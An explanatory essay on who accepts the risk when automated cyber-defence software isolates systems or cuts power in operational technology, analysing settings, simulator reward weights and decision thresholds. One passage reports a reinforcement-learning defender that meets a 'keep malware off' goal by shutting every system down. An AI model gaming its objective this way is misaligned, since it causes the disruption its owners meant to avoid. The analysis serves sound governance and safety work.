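# Who decides acceptable risk when an automated cyber-defence system cuts power or isolates systems

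## What automated cyber defence does when it cuts power or isolates a system

Automated cyber defence is software that detects a suspected attack on a computer network and responds without waiting for a person. It often responds by isolating a device, account or network segment, which means cutting it off from the systems it normally communicates with. Security teams have long used scripts and other automation on office networks. Similar tools are now being introduced in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes such as power, water or manufacturing. In OT, a defensive action can halt a production line or, in the extreme case, leave homes without electricity.

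Cutting power or isolating a system does some harm in the hope of preventing worse. Allowing it is therefore a risk acceptance, which is a decision to proceed knowing that a stated harm may follow. The risk owner is the named person with the authority to accept a risk and the duty to answer for it. Many organisations have not settled who that is. In field notes on the page for the SANS Institute's security course *SEC595*, a practitioner blames delays in real incidents and rehearsals on uncertainty over who leads containment and who may isolate control systems. An automated tool acts without that delay, but someone still had to choose what it may do, perhaps months earlier in a settings menu.

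### From a signal to an action

The sequence starts with signals, which are log entries, network traffic and equipment readings. A run of failed logins is a signal, and so is a program starting on a machine where nobody has used it before.

Next, the software classifies the activity as an attack or as harmless. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four other departments and agencies, describes two methods for OT. Baseline-based detection builds a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Specification-based detection flags anything outside a definition of valid behaviour. The baseline method suits OT networks because they change little from month to month, provided that the learning period covered every mode in which the plant runs. Collington and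 colleagues, writing for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, point out that a nuclear power station calls for different considerations when it is generating and when it is down for an outage. A model that had learned only from months of generation could well raise a false alarm on the first day of maintenance, classifying harmless activity as an attack.

The classification then triggers an action. Microsoft has published a timed example from its Defender security software at QNET, a direct-selling company. At 09:23:20 a malicious program ran on an employee's computer through a legitimate Windows utility, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Over the next 102 seconds the software correlated the alerts, found no sign that the attack had spread to other machines, and selected isolation of the device. Isolation began at 09:25:16 and finished twelve seconds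 later, after which the computer could connect only to Microsoft's security service. The whole sequence took 128 seconds, most of it spent on classification, and no analyst intervened. Microsoft wrote this account itself and included praise from QNET's chief information officer, so it illustrates the sequence working well but doesn't establish how often that happens.

### Why isolating a control system differs from isolating a laptop

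When Defender isolates a laptop, the user loses email and shared files until somebody releases the laptop, which in most offices is only a nuisance.

In OT, the physical process continues after the link is cut. Current keeps flowing through the line and the tank keeps filling, but operators may lose the readings, the ability to send commands, or both. How much they lose depends on where the cut is. A control network has field devices such as sensors at the bottom, then local controllers that regulate the process, then supervisory systems, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which give operators their screens and carry their commands. The business network sits on top, and a plant may run for days without it. If the cut is between a controller and SCADA, the controller typically keeps following its last instructions, but the operators' screens stop updating.

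CISA warns that attacks can cause operators to lose visibility or control, but also that aggressive segmentation of OT can disrupt critical processes and may lead to safety incidents or shutdowns. The agencies want security staff to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. In their examples, shutting down operations may be safer if an intruder has reached the network that carries a plant's safety systems, because that limits the loss to money, but the owner may reasonably keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

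Isolation is tolerable when people can run the process by hand in the meantime, but few are confident that they could. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026), 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% thought they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The other 85% would not necessarily fail, because many isolations would end well within 48 hours. The 40% is more worrying, because an organisation that does not know how long it can run by hand cannot know what risk it is accepting when it lets software cut the link to the control room.

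### Cutting a link and cutting the supply

Isolating a system from the data network cuts off its communication, but electricity does not travel over that network, so customers may notice nothing. Opening a circuit breaker, a switch that connects or disconnects part of a power network, stops the current, and everyone downstream without another source loses power.

Software can control the breakers in a modern substation because networked electronic devices operate them. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025), a study of attacks on substation equipment, describes the intruder's objective as manipulating the messages between those devices to operate breakers and disrupt the grid. A defence tool that opened a breaker would cause the kind of outage such an intruder wants, though it might do so to prevent something worse, such as damage to equipment.

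However, a network cut can sometimes interrupt the power. A substation's data network also carries messages for protection relays, the devices that detect a short circuit and order a breaker to open before the fault does damage. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) warns that forged messages could delay the clearing of a fault or open breakers that should stay closed. It also requires intrusion-prevention tools to leave protection and control functions undisturbed. This requirement makes sense because a tool that blocked the wrong link could also delay a genuine order to open a breaker. Network isolation can therefore be harmless or dangerous, and nobody can judge a proposed action without knowing which link it cuts.

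### Levels of automation, and current practice

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, July 2026), a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, distinguishes three levels.

- **Fixed rules.** The software runs a predefined response at machine speed. Security teams call such a response a playbook, and it amounts to a checklist of steps: on this alert, isolate that device.
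- **Adaptive response within constraints.** The software takes context into account, in a setting that its owners have deliberately kept narrow.
- **Fully agentic defence.** The software selects its own response with no human involvement at the time.

Agentic defence generally means automated cyber defence that chooses among several permitted actions according to context, whereas simpler tools follow a fixed rule. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish it by who has the authority to decide. People approve the design and its constraints beforehand but do not authorise individual responses. By this test, a platform that waits for a person to confirm an action is not agentic, however sophisticated its analysis.

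The line between the upper two levels is blurred. At QNET the software assessed the circumstances, chose isolation as the most likely way to contain the attack, and carried it out without asking anyone. That meets much of the paper's definition of agentic defence, though it involved only one office computer. Yazdinejad and colleagues consider fully agentic systems largely conceptual or at an early stage, which seems right for power grids but slightly out of date for offices. Labels don't help much either. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response in Security Orchestration Automation* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) reserves "automated" for systems that a human has to start, which would exclude most of what vendors sell under that name. It is safer to ask what a given tool can do without prior approval.

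The Balsillie paper describes a scenario in which a defence system in an electricity substation network detects apparently malicious commands to protection relays and rates the threat as high-confidence. Within milliseconds it isolates network segments, reroutes the control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that, in current practice, such automatic actions would typically be limited to the network, and safety policies would prohibit the software from altering relay logic or performing physical switching without human authorisation. They offer this as a general description without survey evidence, but official advice is similar. The CISA and ASD's ACSC guide *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, advises owners to limit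 active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop.

### What is in use

Automatic isolation is a working product in offices. Microsoft limits the newest version to workstations, sets a time limit for each isolation and lets customers exempt services that must keep running. Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* lists two related actions: blocking a suspicious device's communications and suspending a compromised user account.

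Hospitals run ordinary workstations, but also building automation and environmental monitoring, which CISA counts as OT. The published summaries of the 2026 industrial surveys give no separate figure for hospitals, so it is unclear how many let software isolate machines without human approval. Microsoft's restriction to workstations is only partly reassuring, since a nurse may read drug charts on one.

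Companies can already buy software that automatically cuts connections in operational technology (OT). According to Darktrace's *Three ways AI secures operational technology*, the security company's OT product blocks only the risky behaviour and leaves the equipment working. Customers can set it to act alone or to wait for human confirmation, for each device or subnet. Takepoint Research surveyed industrial organisations about AI in OT security, and Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0% had agentic AI in production for some OT security function and 16.2% were piloting it. The most common use of AI was detecting threats and raising alerts, at 33.8%. Nozomi and another OT security vendor sponsored the survey. The published figures do not separate agents that sort alerts from agents that cut connections, so the share of organisations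 with agentic software that isolates OT equipment is probably below 5%.

A larger figure comes from a survey by Palo Alto Networks, also a vendor, of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at critical infrastructure operators. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 15% of them contain incidents in minutes through automation, up from 10% a year earlier, and 51% want to do so within twelve months. "Automation" here includes fixed rules, and some of the containment may well happen on office systems. The two surveys are compatible. OT operators mostly use these tools for monitoring, while a minority let them act and many more intend to.

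Software's ability to operate physical equipment is separate from its permission to do so. In another SANS survey, about 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26% of the deployments in operation can write data or commands back to control systems, and that respondents were unsure about another 26%. These tools are for production rather than defence, but they show that AI software in some plants already has a path to the machinery, and that some owners could not say whether theirs did.

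Research prototypes go further than the products, but they run on test networks where mistakes do no harm. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the defending software had to protect a practice network of 37 machines for two hours, roughly the time the automated attacker needed to reach its goals unopposed. The network imitated an office that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. The software's task was to minimise the combined operational costs of the attack and the defence, so needless disruption counted against it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose among responses that include adding firewall rules, ending processes, changing credentials and isolating machines. The model's choices vary somewhat by chance, so the same evidence may produce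 different responses, which would be a drawback in any system that might one day affect a substation. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London judged that trained defence agents had rudimentary capabilities and were years from operational use. Language-model defenders have arrived since, but in 2025 Huang and colleagues still described limited industry adoption, with much of the research reducing a complicated response to pressing a button in a controlled test.

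### An invented substation

In this invented example, an electricity distributor uses an automated defence tool to monitor a substation. The tool can (a) isolate the substation's control gateway, the computer that relays readings to the control room and commands from it, or (b) open a breaker that supplies homes and a hospital. Action (b) goes beyond normal current practice.

Under (a), the supply normally continues, but the control room can no longer monitor or operate the substation and may have to send a crew. Under (b), the homes lose power immediately and the hospital relies on whatever standby generation it has. A distributor might still want (b) available because an orderly shutdown can be less dangerous than leaving live equipment under an intruder's control. CISA gives the same reason for shutting down a plant whose safety network has been compromised.

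The distributor can control the tool in several ways. For (a), it can give pre-authorisation, which is permission in advance for a defined action under defined conditions. It would record that permission in the tool's operating limits, which state in writing which actions the tool may take, on which equipment, when and for how long. For (b), it can require approval, which is a person's consent before the action runs. Override is a person's power to stop or reverse an action that the system has begun. In Defender, staff do this by selecting the contained device or account and releasing it, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Rollback returns systems to their state before the defensive action, by reconnecting the gateway for (a) or closing the breaker for (b). Closing the breaker restores power but does not undo harm to a patient during the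 outage.

The tool can make two kinds of error. It can act on a false alarm, such as when a contractor logs in at an odd hour to do legitimate work, and cut off the control room's view of the substation or the hospital's power. It can also fail to act on an attack, because it classified the intruder's commands as routine or because the evidence fell below its threshold for responding. The intruder, rather than the tool, may then open the breaker. Microsoft claims 99% precision for its isolation verdicts, which implies that about one verdict in a hundred targets a harmless machine. That figure does not measure how many attacks the software misses. If a distributor sets the same detector to act on weaker evidence, the tool will miss fewer attacks but cut off more harmless equipment.

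## Finding the settings that already accept a risk

Several of a tool's settings, including how strong the evidence must be before it acts, determine which harms it will cause and which it will let happen. The people who chose those settings may have worked for the supplier and may have thought of the job as tuning.

It works best to start with the equipment and work back to the software. The reviewer lists everything the tool can do to the equipment, including actions that are currently switched off, and works out what would make each one run unattended. This usually depends on a combination of settings: the alert type, the score threshold, the list of exempt machines and the duration. The reviewer then asks who chose each value, when, and how much harm they expected a mistake to cause. If a value came with the product and nobody reviewed it, the organisation has accepted a risk without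 deciding to.

BCS advises owners of critical infrastructure to break their systems down as far as practical and assess each part separately before automating it. The search for settings that already accept a risk should also cover each part separately, because one tool may have sensible settings for the billing office and unsafe ones for the pumping station.

### Eight places to look

The column on who sets each value is a generalisation, which an organisation should replace with names.

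| Setting | What it trades | Who usually sets it | Sign that nobody examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | A low threshold accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks | Supplier, then an analyst trying to reduce noise | Laptops and control gateways have the same value |
| Permitted actions | A longer list gives more ways to stop an intruder and more ways to disrupt the plant | Security engineer, from the supplier's menu | The list includes actions that nobody has rehearsed on site |
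| Exempted equipment | An exemption keeps a machine running, along with any intruder on it | Security staff, often after a complaint from operations | The list names retired machines and omits new ones |
| Duration of isolation | A long limit prolongs the loss of service, while a short one may reconnect an intruder | Supplier | Nobody can say how long the plant runs without the link |
| Behaviour when communication fails | Staying isolated may strand equipment, while reconnecting may readmit the attacker | Developer or installer | Nobody has unplugged the tool to find out |
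| Cost weights | They put a price on lost service relative to a successful attack | Developer | Restarting any machine costs the same, whatever it does |
| Supplier defaults | They substitute the supplier's balance of harms for the owner's | Supplier | The configuration still matches the factory settings |
| Automatic updates | They bring quick protection from new attacks, and changes that nobody on site has tested | Supplier, with the IT department's consent | Nobody knows the date of the last change |

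The right detection threshold can change from month to month. Maintenance makes false alarms more likely, and BCS points out that upgrades during a planned outage also raise the chance of introducing a real cyber incident. The balance of harms therefore changes during an outage even if the owner leaves the threshold alone.

Alongside the list of permitted actions, Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a second list of things the tool may never alter, such as protection relays and the safety logic in local controllers, with an exception under "emergency authority". Anyone who finds a similar clause should check who can invoke it and whether the software can do so by itself. The list of permitted actions may also be hard to change later if the defender learns its own behaviour. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from CSET and the Alan Turing Institute's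 security research centre, CETaS, explains that the design of the neural network in such defenders fixes the available actions before training begins. At the time, it was unclear how anyone could add or remove an action afterwards.

A time limit on isolation protects operations, but when it expires the tool reconnects a machine that the intruder may still be on. Yazdinejad and colleagues would let only a person extend the limit, so somebody has to be available when it runs out. The right length depends on how long the plant can manage without the link, which many practitioners in the SANS survey did not know.

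It is hard to learn from a manual how a tool behaves during a failure, because the manual may describe only what happens when everything is connected. Suppose the electricity distributor's tool isolates the control gateway and then loses contact with its own management server. The isolation might last until an engineer drives to the substation, or it might lapse at once. Commands can also go missing while every connection is working. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited a research simulator in which software agents defend an imitation company network. If an agent is still busy with its previous action, the simulator discards any new order without an error message and records only that the agent was idle. When Rice and colleagues had an automatic supervisor send orders without checking whether the agents were busy, only 60.5% of the orders took effect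 with one defender and 35.8% with another. An owner could find such a fault by comparing the orders sent with the actions carried out, but not from a log of the actions alone.

Defaults and updates are easy to miss because they take effect without anyone in the organisation doing anything. An update can change how readily a tool acts while the displayed threshold stays the same, because a new detection model may give the same activity a higher score. BCS reports that users of existing security tools have trouble finding out when the signatures (the patterns that identify known attacks) were last updated. One check is to replay a week of ordinary recorded traffic through the old and new versions and compare what each would have isolated.

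### Putting a price on disruption

Cost weights matter most in agentic defence trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulation, receives a score after each step, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to raise its total. The developer has to include every harm in the score, or the software won't learn to avoid it.

Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it can achieve by turning them all off. The software in this example works as specified, but whoever wrote the goal gave lost service a weight of zero. An electricity company would notice this mistake in the first test. A weight that is too low, but not zero, is harder to spot because the agent will behave sensibly most of the time and cut off slightly too much.

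Commercial suppliers generally don't publish such weights, but researchers do. The best-known set is from CAGE Challenge 2, a competition to write software that defends a simulated network of 13 machines supporting a factory. The defence researchers who released the challenge, the TTCP CAGE working group, presented it in their *Call for Submissions* as a problem that needed more research before such software could become operational. These weights were never meant for a real factory, but they show how much a short scoring rule can decide.

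### The exchange rate in CAGE 2

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the rule. At every time step the defender receives:

score = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × D

H is the number of ordinary machines, and S the number of servers, under the attacker's full control. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine (resets it to a known good state) during that step, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, on which the network depends. The best possible score is zero.

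The "−1" is there because the attacker starts with one machine that the defender can never clean. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this rule prevents trivial defence strategies, so the designers had evidently considered that software might win in ways they did not want.

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), which reuses the same penalties, states that the penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption this causes to a working system. Dividing the penalty for each type of harm by the restoration penalty shows how many restorations are weighted the same as preventing that harm.

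| Event | Points lost | Equivalent in restores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls an ordinary machine for one step | 0.1 | One tenth |
| Attacker controls a server for one step | 1 | 1 |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server for one step | 10 | 10 |

Restoring an ordinary machine loses the defender one point and saves a tenth of a point per step, so on these figures alone it improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps. For a server, the threshold is one step. If the attacker holds all four of the other machines on the office part of the network for 100 steps, the defender loses 4 × 0.1 × 100 = 40 points, the same as for four steps of disruption to the factory's server. The rule therefore gives these two outcomes equal weight, without naming either harm. A factory manager might well think that four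 interruptions to production are much worse than four infected office computers, while a data protection officer might think the reverse.

It also deducts one point for a restore whichever machine the defender resets, so taking down the server that the factory needs loses as many points as resetting a spare office computer. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an itemised list in which ordinary machines in the operational part of the network count for 0.1, the same as office machines.

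Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested how such penalties affect behaviour. They trained one set of agents on the standard CAGE 2 scoring and another on a simpler goal, which gave a point for each step in which the attacker had got no further than the office machines and held none of them except its starting point. Over 100 steps, the agents with standard scoring restored office machines about 16 times, servers in the middle of the network about 57 times and the operational server about 12 times. The agents with the simpler goal restored office machines 63 times, the middle servers 3 times and the operational server less than once. Bates and colleagues suspect that the tenfold difference in penalties discouraged the first group from cleaning office machines, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the factory.

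The scoring weights are probably only part of the explanation. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard scoring lost about 99 points per 100 steps under it. The leading competition entries in Kiely and colleagues' results lost between 11 and 14 against the same type of attacker. Since each restore loses a point, those entries cannot have averaged more than about 14 restores, against 86 for Bates and colleagues' agents. The same weights therefore produced very different amounts of disruption, depending on how well the software had learned. An owner needs to know the weights and also count the software's actions in testing.

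The simpler goal did not remove the value judgement either. Its agents let the attacker gain full control of far fewer important machines, which Bates and colleagues consider much better aligned with security objectives. However, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per 100 steps, compared with 0.03 under the standard scoring. Both figures are low, but this disruption is presumably the worst outcome for the factory, and it became about nine times as frequent. A security team and a production manager could choose different agents based on these results.

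Other simulators set different penalties. Yawning Titan, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory released, deducts 10 points for isolating a machine, 1 for restoring one and nothing for reconnecting one, and it awards half a point for doing nothing. In the part of the scoring that Bates and colleagues reproduce, compromised machines incur no penalty until the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their size. CAGE 2 has no isolation action, so the two simulators cannot be compared on the action that matters most in practice.

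Rice and colleagues found that CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition, also deducts one point for each restore, but the reward tables in its instructions omit this. The deduction is in the program code, where a comment describes it as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. It made up 41.4% of the points lost by one of the two defenders that researchers use as baselines. The simulator deducts the point even for restores that it discards. Participants had reported parts of this publicly, but anyone relying on the instructions would have misjudged what the software was learning to avoid.

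Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses in this way. Whoever writes a fixed playbook also decides how serious disruption is, but there is usually no number to look up, so the searcher has to infer that decision from the rules. For example, if a rule isolates a server after one suspicious login, its writer has treated an hour without that server as less serious than whatever the login might lead to.

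### Why technical staff end up choosing

Speed is the usual explanation for leaving this decision to the engineer who configures the software. Lohn and colleagues observe that an agent loses its advantage if it waits for approval at every step, so the decision has to be made earlier, when that engineer is the person available. This is a good reason to decide in advance, but it does not explain why an engineer should be the one to do it, since a plant manager could also decide beforehand.

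The need for specialist knowledge explains more of it. A manager who wanted to set the CAGE 2 weights would first have to understand what a time step is and how the software learns from its score. Lohn and colleagues describe how ready-made simulators separated the specialists who understand the application from those who train the agents. This made research easier, but it also means the person training an agent can receive the weights with the simulator and have no reason to question them. Many organisations have neither kind of specialist and will rely on whoever installs the product. The report cites a 2021 finding that half of UK businesses, about 680,000, lacked basic cyber security skills.

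In industrial plants, the security team knows what the tool can do and the operators know what happens to the boiler when the link goes down, so setting isolation limits takes both groups. BCS notes that OT security is a relatively new role and that employers often add it to somebody's existing workload. Staff whose main concern is safe operation may see it as a distraction. This makes it easy to postpone a meeting about isolation limits, and the tool keeps its default settings until the meeting happens.

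Procurement can settle which risks are accepted even before the system is installed. A buyer may compare products by price and detection rate without asking what each one does to a machine after a false alarm, then sign a contract that lets the supplier update the software at any time. Operations staff may then be able to choose only between the supplier's two or three modes. Lohn and colleagues add that suppliers' concern for intellectual property obscures both what cyber defence systems can do and the reasoning behind them. A customer may therefore know that a tool isolates machines that score above 80 but be unable to learn what goes into the score.

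Finally, these values look like engineering facts. A restore penalty of 1.0 may sit in a file among network addresses and memory limits and look just as uncontroversial. Researchers reused the CAGE 2 penalties in 2025, and the penalty for a restore was still one point in CAGE 4. Every reuse makes the number look better established, although nobody has measured the cost of disruption in a real factory and arrived at 1.0. Bates and colleagues object to the "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" that such scoring creates between attacks and defensive actions. Asking where a number came from is often enough to show that it reflects somebody's opinion about which loss matters more.

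### Who sets the level of autonomy

In 2023, Lohn and colleagues reported that companies rather than policymakers decide how much autonomy automated cyber-defence systems have. The claim has been influential but has little support. The report drew on 23 interviews, and its footnote for this claim cites just one, with a UK government expert in December 2022.

More recent evidence suggests this is still broadly true, although customers and governments now have a somewhat larger role. Darktrace and Microsoft let customers restrict what their products do automatically, but only by choosing among options the supplier designed. Governments now give more specific advice, such as the nine-agency guide on AI in OT, but the decision remains with the company. Yazdinejad and colleagues compared the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's AI recommendation and the UN's work on state behaviour in cyberspace.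 They concluded in July 2026 that all three express relevant values but none turns them into enforceable limits on machine-speed defence. Their comparison does not cover national rules for particular industries, so an energy regulator somewhere may already have set such a limit.

### Authority moves to design time

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue more generally that safe operation may require action within milliseconds, while human authorisation takes minutes or longer. They call this the governance latency gap. Nobody can exercise judgement in that time, so people must decide what is permissible beforehand, when they design and configure the system. Rules that hold someone responsible for deciding at the moment of action would then apply to nobody, so accountability has to attach to the people who designed, supplied and deployed the system.

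The conclusion is persuasive, but the premise about speed does not hold for every action. It may hold for their substation, where a delay could let failures cascade, but the response at QNET took about two minutes. Lohn and colleagues note that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. A person could decide in some of these cases. If the owner still lets the software act alone, perhaps to avoid staffing a control desk at night, the owner has chosen to move the authority to design time. That may be reasonable, but the owner should not present it as technically necessary.

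Yazdinejad and colleagues also associate moving the decision to design time mainly with agentic systems, but a fixed rule moves even more of it there. Whoever writes a fixed rule chooses the exact response in advance, whereas the designers of an agentic system set only the boundaries and weights, and the software chooses within them. In both cases people decide before the alert arrives, but the designers of an agentic system may not have foreseen the particular action the software takes. They therefore have to examine the worst action the settings allow as well as the likely one.

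Their proposed safeguard shows how hard it is to avoid design-time choices. The system must hand over to a person, or restrict itself to safer actions, if too much time has passed, its confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the effects on outside organisations are too great. Each of these four conditions needs a numerical threshold, so an owner who adopts the rule has four more settings to add to the inventory, though a non-specialist can at least understand their names.

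### Which settings engineers should keep

Sending every value to a senior manager would be a mistake. Lohn and colleagues calculate that ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings, give a defender a thousand possible actions. A manager asked to approve a thousand values would sign without reading them, and the signature would make it look as if someone had examined them. Engineers can also use tests to choose many settings, such as how much memory to reserve for logs or how to match two alerts from the same intrusion. Because attack methods change, an engineer who needs a committee's permission to adjust a detection rule may adjust it too late.

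The results from Bates and colleagues offer some support for dividing the work between risk owners and engineers. Their agents generally kept attackers out better when given a simple statement of the goal than when given a detailed list of penalties. A risk owner can understand and argue about a simple goal, and engineers can then work out how to train software to meet it. But disruptions to the operational server rose, so the risk owner would also have to see the test results.

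Engineers can choose a setting themselves unless changing it would change who loses a service, for how long, or on how much evidence. A practical test is to move the value across its plausible range and see whether any of those three things changes. If one does, the risk owner should choose the value or, more conveniently, a range within which the engineer may adjust it. Organisations that buy the tool before deciding how much risk they can tolerate tend to discover their tolerance from its settings. BCS says an organisation has to define how much risk its processes can tolerate first, because that guides how much automation is possible.

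In the invented substation, the distributor's engineers could decide how the tool combines evidence from the firewall and the gateway, as long as they showed that this did not change how often the gateway went offline. They should not decide alone that an isolation may last six hours, because the control room cannot operate the substation during that time. They also should not decide whether the tool reconnects the gateway automatically when the management server fails. Reconnecting may let an intruder back in, while staying disconnected leaves the control room unable to monitor the substation, and the people who run the network will have to deal with the consequences of either choice.

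## Weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting

A risk owner setting a detection threshold needs a way to compare the damage from needless isolations with the damage from missed attacks. Weather forecasters and doctors face the same kind of choice, and researchers in both fields have for decades studied a short rule that also applies to cyber defence. The rule requires only three numbers, but the risk owner will probably have to guess at least one.

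### The basic rule

Suppose the tool has raised an alarm. Let p be the probability that the alarm is a real attack, L the harm that acting would avert if it is, and C the harm that the action causes either way. If the tool acts, it does harm C for certain. If it waits, the expected harm is p × L, the average loss over many similar alarms. Acting is therefore better when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

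An action that does 10 units of harm and averts 50 is worth taking once p exceeds 20%. The units can be pounds, hours or points, as long as L and C use the same unit.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, uses this rule to measure what a forecast is worth to different users. It credits the underlying model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Someone with cheap precautions and a lot to lose should act on a small chance of a storm, while someone with expensive precautions should wait for a more confident forecast.

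Doctors use an equivalent rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For a defensive action, B is L − C, because the action does harm even when it stops an attack, and H is C. Substituting these values gives the same threshold as before, C/L.

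### The substation in numbers

Every number in this example is invented. At the distributor's substation, one event in 1,000 is part of an attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events.

Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. The probability p that an alarm is real is therefore 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%. Most people would guess much closer to 99% because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

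In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the calculation to a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the share of attacks it catches. The same is true of the substation figures, where catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would raise p by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.15% would raise it to about 40%.

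A 1% false-alarm rate is a reasonable assumption for detectors that look for unusual behaviour. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) puts most research systems at around one false alarm per hundred harmless samples, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. He also warns that test data contain far too many attacks, which make up 40% of the samples in one data set he cites. On data like that, 98.5% of the substation detector's alarms would be correct, so even an honest test report could leave a buyer badly wrong about p. Microsoft's claimed 99% precision is a figure for p, but it reflects the mix of attacks and harmless activity among Microsoft's customers, so a distributor can't assume it for a substation.

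Now suppose that a successful attack would do 100 points of harm and that either action would avert all of it.

| Action | C | Threshold (C/L) | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the control gateway | 2 | 2% | 9% | Act |
| Open the breaker | 40 | 40% | 9% | Don't act |

Over the 1,098 alarms, never acting would result in 9,900 points of harm, from 99 attacks at 100 points each. Isolating the gateway every time would result in 2,196 points, and opening the breaker every time would result in 43,920. Ten out of eleven isolations would be mistaken, but the distributor would still be much better off than if it never acted. This may be hard to explain to the engineer who has to drive out and reconnect the gateway.

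The rule compares each action only with doing nothing. If isolating the gateway averts all the harm, the distributor has no reason to open the breaker at any value of p, because isolation prevents the same harm and causes less. Opening the breaker is worth considering only for attacks that isolation would not stop, such as malicious commands already stored in equipment inside the substation.

The tool can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between ignoring alarms and acting on every one, which is costly when attackers are rare. In the substation, an alarm from a second detector with the same error rates would raise p from 9% to about 91%, enough to justify even opening the breaker, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. A contractor who logs in at an odd hour may well set off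 both, in which case the second alarm adds very little evidence. Waiting also gives a real intruder time to do some of the damage, which reduces L.

### Whose harm counts

Suppose the distributor counts only its own losses from opening the breaker, such as lost sales and repair crews' overtime, and puts C at 5. The threshold falls to 5%, below the unchanged p of 9%, so the tool opens the breaker. The hospital is no safer, and the decision has changed only because the distributor left out 35 points of harm to other people.

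This calculation keeps L at 100, which is reasonable if L is mostly damage to transformers that the distributor owns. If L were mainly a long blackout for the same customers, a company that ignored them would have to reduce L as well as C, and reducing both in the same proportion would leave the threshold at 40%. Ignoring customers therefore distorts the decision most when the action harms them but mainly protects the company, as a precautionary power cut does when it saves the company's transformers.

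A reviewer can check for this by asking whose losses C and L include. If both leave out residents and the hospital, the threshold isn't usable for the breaker, however careful the calculation.

### Estimating the harm of a power cut

To include the residents, the distributor has to estimate what a power cut does to them. Research on past blackouts helps, although its estimates vary widely.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared deaths on that day and the next two with the number their model predicted without a blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain (95% interval 28 to 300) and 6 in Portugal (65 fewer to 73 more). In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez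 and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain (35 fewer to 330 more).

Officials had confirmed seven deaths in Spain. A company that based C on confirmed deaths alone could therefore set it too low by a factor of more than 20. However, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week. They suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Whether a death brought forward by a few days should count as much as any other is a moral question, and the answer changes C considerably.

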